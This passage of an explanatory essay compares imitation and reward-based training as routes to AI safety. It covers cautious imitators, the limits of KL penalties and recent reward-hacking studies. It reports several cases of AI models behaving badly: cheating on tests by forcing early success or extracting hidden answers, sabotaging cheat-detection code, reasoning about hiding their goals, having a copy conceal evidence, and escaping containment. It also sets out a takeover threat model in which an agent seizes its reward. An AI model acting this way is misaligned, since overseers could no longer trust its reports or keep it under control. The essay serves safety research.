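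It did much better in a toy example, where it recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million possible descriptions of the travel agent. In 20 simulated runs, each with about 12,300 requests, it asked the agent 487 times on average, about 4% of the time, and no client quit.

Unlike most earlier theory, the proofs don't assume that the world resets after a mistake, as when the kart game put the kart back on the track. But they require the true description to be on the list from the start, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. Setting α also requires an estimate of w, which they can't give in general. The guarantee about rare events holds only if the world responds to an action in the same way whether the cook or the imitator chose it.

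*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that introduced the result, presents it as a limit on what an inner planner could accomplish. One commenter replied that the number of questions could be impossibly large. If there were a million wrong descriptions and each was wrong at a different moment, each answer would rule out only one, so the imitator might have to ask a million times. A reply called this "preposterous" in the real world, where a single observation would usually rule out a large share of the wrong descriptions.

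The commenter who worried about the number of questions also pointed out that training a neural network usually finds one good description rather than a list of them, so checking for disagreement would mean maintaining many models at once. That would take more compute, and it wouldn't help if all the models were wrong in the same way.

### Reward with a penalty for acting unlike people

Developers don't have to choose between imitation and reward. They can reward a model and also penalise it for moving away from the base model, which imitates people:

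> maximise E[ reward ] − λ × KL(π ‖ base)
>
> KL(π ‖ base) = E[ log π(actions) − log base(actions) ], averaged over what π does

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the new policy π always takes an action that the base model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, the KL term is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the base model gives the action a probability of zero, the term is infinite, as it was for the robot that stacked blocks slowly. A penalty like this helped AlphaStar learn to play StarCraft. It also looks like a sensible safety measure, because an agent can't make a habit of something that people would never do.

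*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a flaw in this reasoning. The penalty measures distance from the imitator, which is uncertain about people and so gives some probability to things they would never do. Suppose a teacher would never ignore a student for a whole conversation, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1 in 20,000. An agent that always stays silent is then infinitely far from the teacher but only 9.9 nats from the imitator.

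This matters most in new situations. A careful imitator has to give some weight to the idea that people behave normally until something unprecedented happens and then do whatever brings the most reward. Past behaviour can't count against this idea, because the unprecedented thing hasn't happened yet. The idea is also easy to state. If it takes 20 more bits to write down than the ordinary description of people, an imitator that prefers simple descriptions will give it about a millionth as much weight. An agent that acts on it would therefore incur a total penalty of at most about log 1,000,000, or 14, over the rest of its life.

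More data barely helps, because simple but unprecedented events keep happening. The paper compares this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The KL penalty is still better than some alternatives. The paper shows that total variation, another common measure of distance, would be unsafe even with a perfect imitator. Under that measure, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely, and those are the actions the designers were worried about.

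To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. Mixtral, an openly released language model, served as the base model and also played the student. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers set a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation because a constant penalty did not restrain the agent once it had found a strategy that scored well.

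With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used much of its budget at the beginning to establish the silence. After that, the base model predicted silence, so staying silent used almost none of it. With a budget of 10, the agent did this less consistently. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the untrained base model's teaching above the larger-budget agent's 88.7% of the time, and above the smaller-budget agent's 84.7% of the time.

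With a budget of 10, an agent should be able to make a habit only of behaviour that has a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is trying to talk. In longer conversations, where the same budget allows less departure per word, silence was at least as common. Developers who watch only the penalty per word could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour.

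The experiment shows that an agent can stay close to an imitator by a formal measure while behaving very little like a person. However, it used only a handful of training runs and a model that is now old, and the result, a silent teacher, was not a catastrophe. It also didn't test the most worrying part of the theory, that seizing control of the reward is a simple strategy too.

As a remedy, the paper proposes measuring the penalty from the cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as the true description is among those this imitator treats as plausible, the penalty is at least as strict as one measured from the person directly. In the teacher example, if even one plausible description rules out silence, the penalty for silence is infinite. Nobody has found an efficient way to build this imitator for large models. The researchers suggest that comparing several models might be a step towards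 it, but they are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible.

### What reward has done so far

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the problem has become more general now that models can reason about how people evaluate them. It also reports evidence that a model that learns to cheat in one setting may then misbehave in others.

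In a study Anthropic reported in November 2025, researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats worked. One trick was to make the test program quit early and report success. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide those goals.

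Imitation may be partly responsible for this. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation is that cheating goes together with other bad behaviour in the text that models learn to imitate in pretraining, so a model that learns to cheat from reward also starts to act like the kind of character who cheats.

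Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried in June to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted such attempts:

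| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. It also noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so reward may not be the only cause.

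METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR about cases in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. AI developers also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which agents got around restrictions meant to contain them.

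None of this directly compares reward with imitation, since all these systems began as imitators and nobody has a pure imitator of similar ability to compare them with. A faithful imitator would also cheat on tests, about as often as people do. But reward makes a cheat more common when it works, and it can also reinforce cheats that no person has thought of.

### What developers would give up

Developers who relied on imitation alone would lose much of what reward has added to their systems in mathematics, games and robotics. They could keep some of it by using reward with a strict penalty, but the penalty is the same for a brilliant idea and a terrible one if people would be equally unlikely to think of either. If an imitator of human players gives a Go move a probability of 1 in 10,000, the penalty is 9.2, whether the move is a blunder or one of AlphaGo Zero's discoveries.

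An imitator that asks for help also takes up people's time. If it asked as often as the one in the travel agency, a company using it for a million decisions a day would have to answer about 40,000 questions. Cohen and his colleagues accept drawbacks like this. In the paper on the penalty, they say their approach offers no route to the best possible performance, only to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

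Cohen and Hutter think that is worth it because they consider the alternative so dangerous. They cite their earlier work with Michael Osborne, which sets out plausible conditions under which a sufficiently competent long-term planner would probably cause human extinction. Such an agent could secure its reward by taking control of whatever delivers it and stopping people from interfering. Cohen and Hutter therefore want regulators to restrict the spread of long-term planning agents without heavily burdening imitators. These restrictions would also reduce the competitive pressure to use reward, since a developer that gave it up alone would probably fall behind its rivals.

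Bengio, Richardson and colleagues make a more restrictive proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no stake in what people do with its answers. Its training would never use the effects of those answers on the world. Separate code that people could inspect would do any planning, and the predictor would check the code's proposed actions.

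Cohen also co-wrote that proposal, although it presents imitation as riskier than his paper with Hutter does. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that learns to predict human text may also acquire human drives, such as self-preservation. The two positions are compatible, because a machine could resist being switched off, as a person might, without wanting to exterminate anyone. But if extinction is the only concern, a faithful copy of a person may be safe enough, whereas Bengio's team would prefer a system that doesn't act like a person at all.

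Steven Byrnes argues that imitators can't go on learning for years as people do. If he is right, developers who gave up reward would also give up the most powerful kinds of AI, a greater loss than any of these proposals suggest. Cohen and Hutter might accept that loss, since they want regulators to restrict most of those systems.
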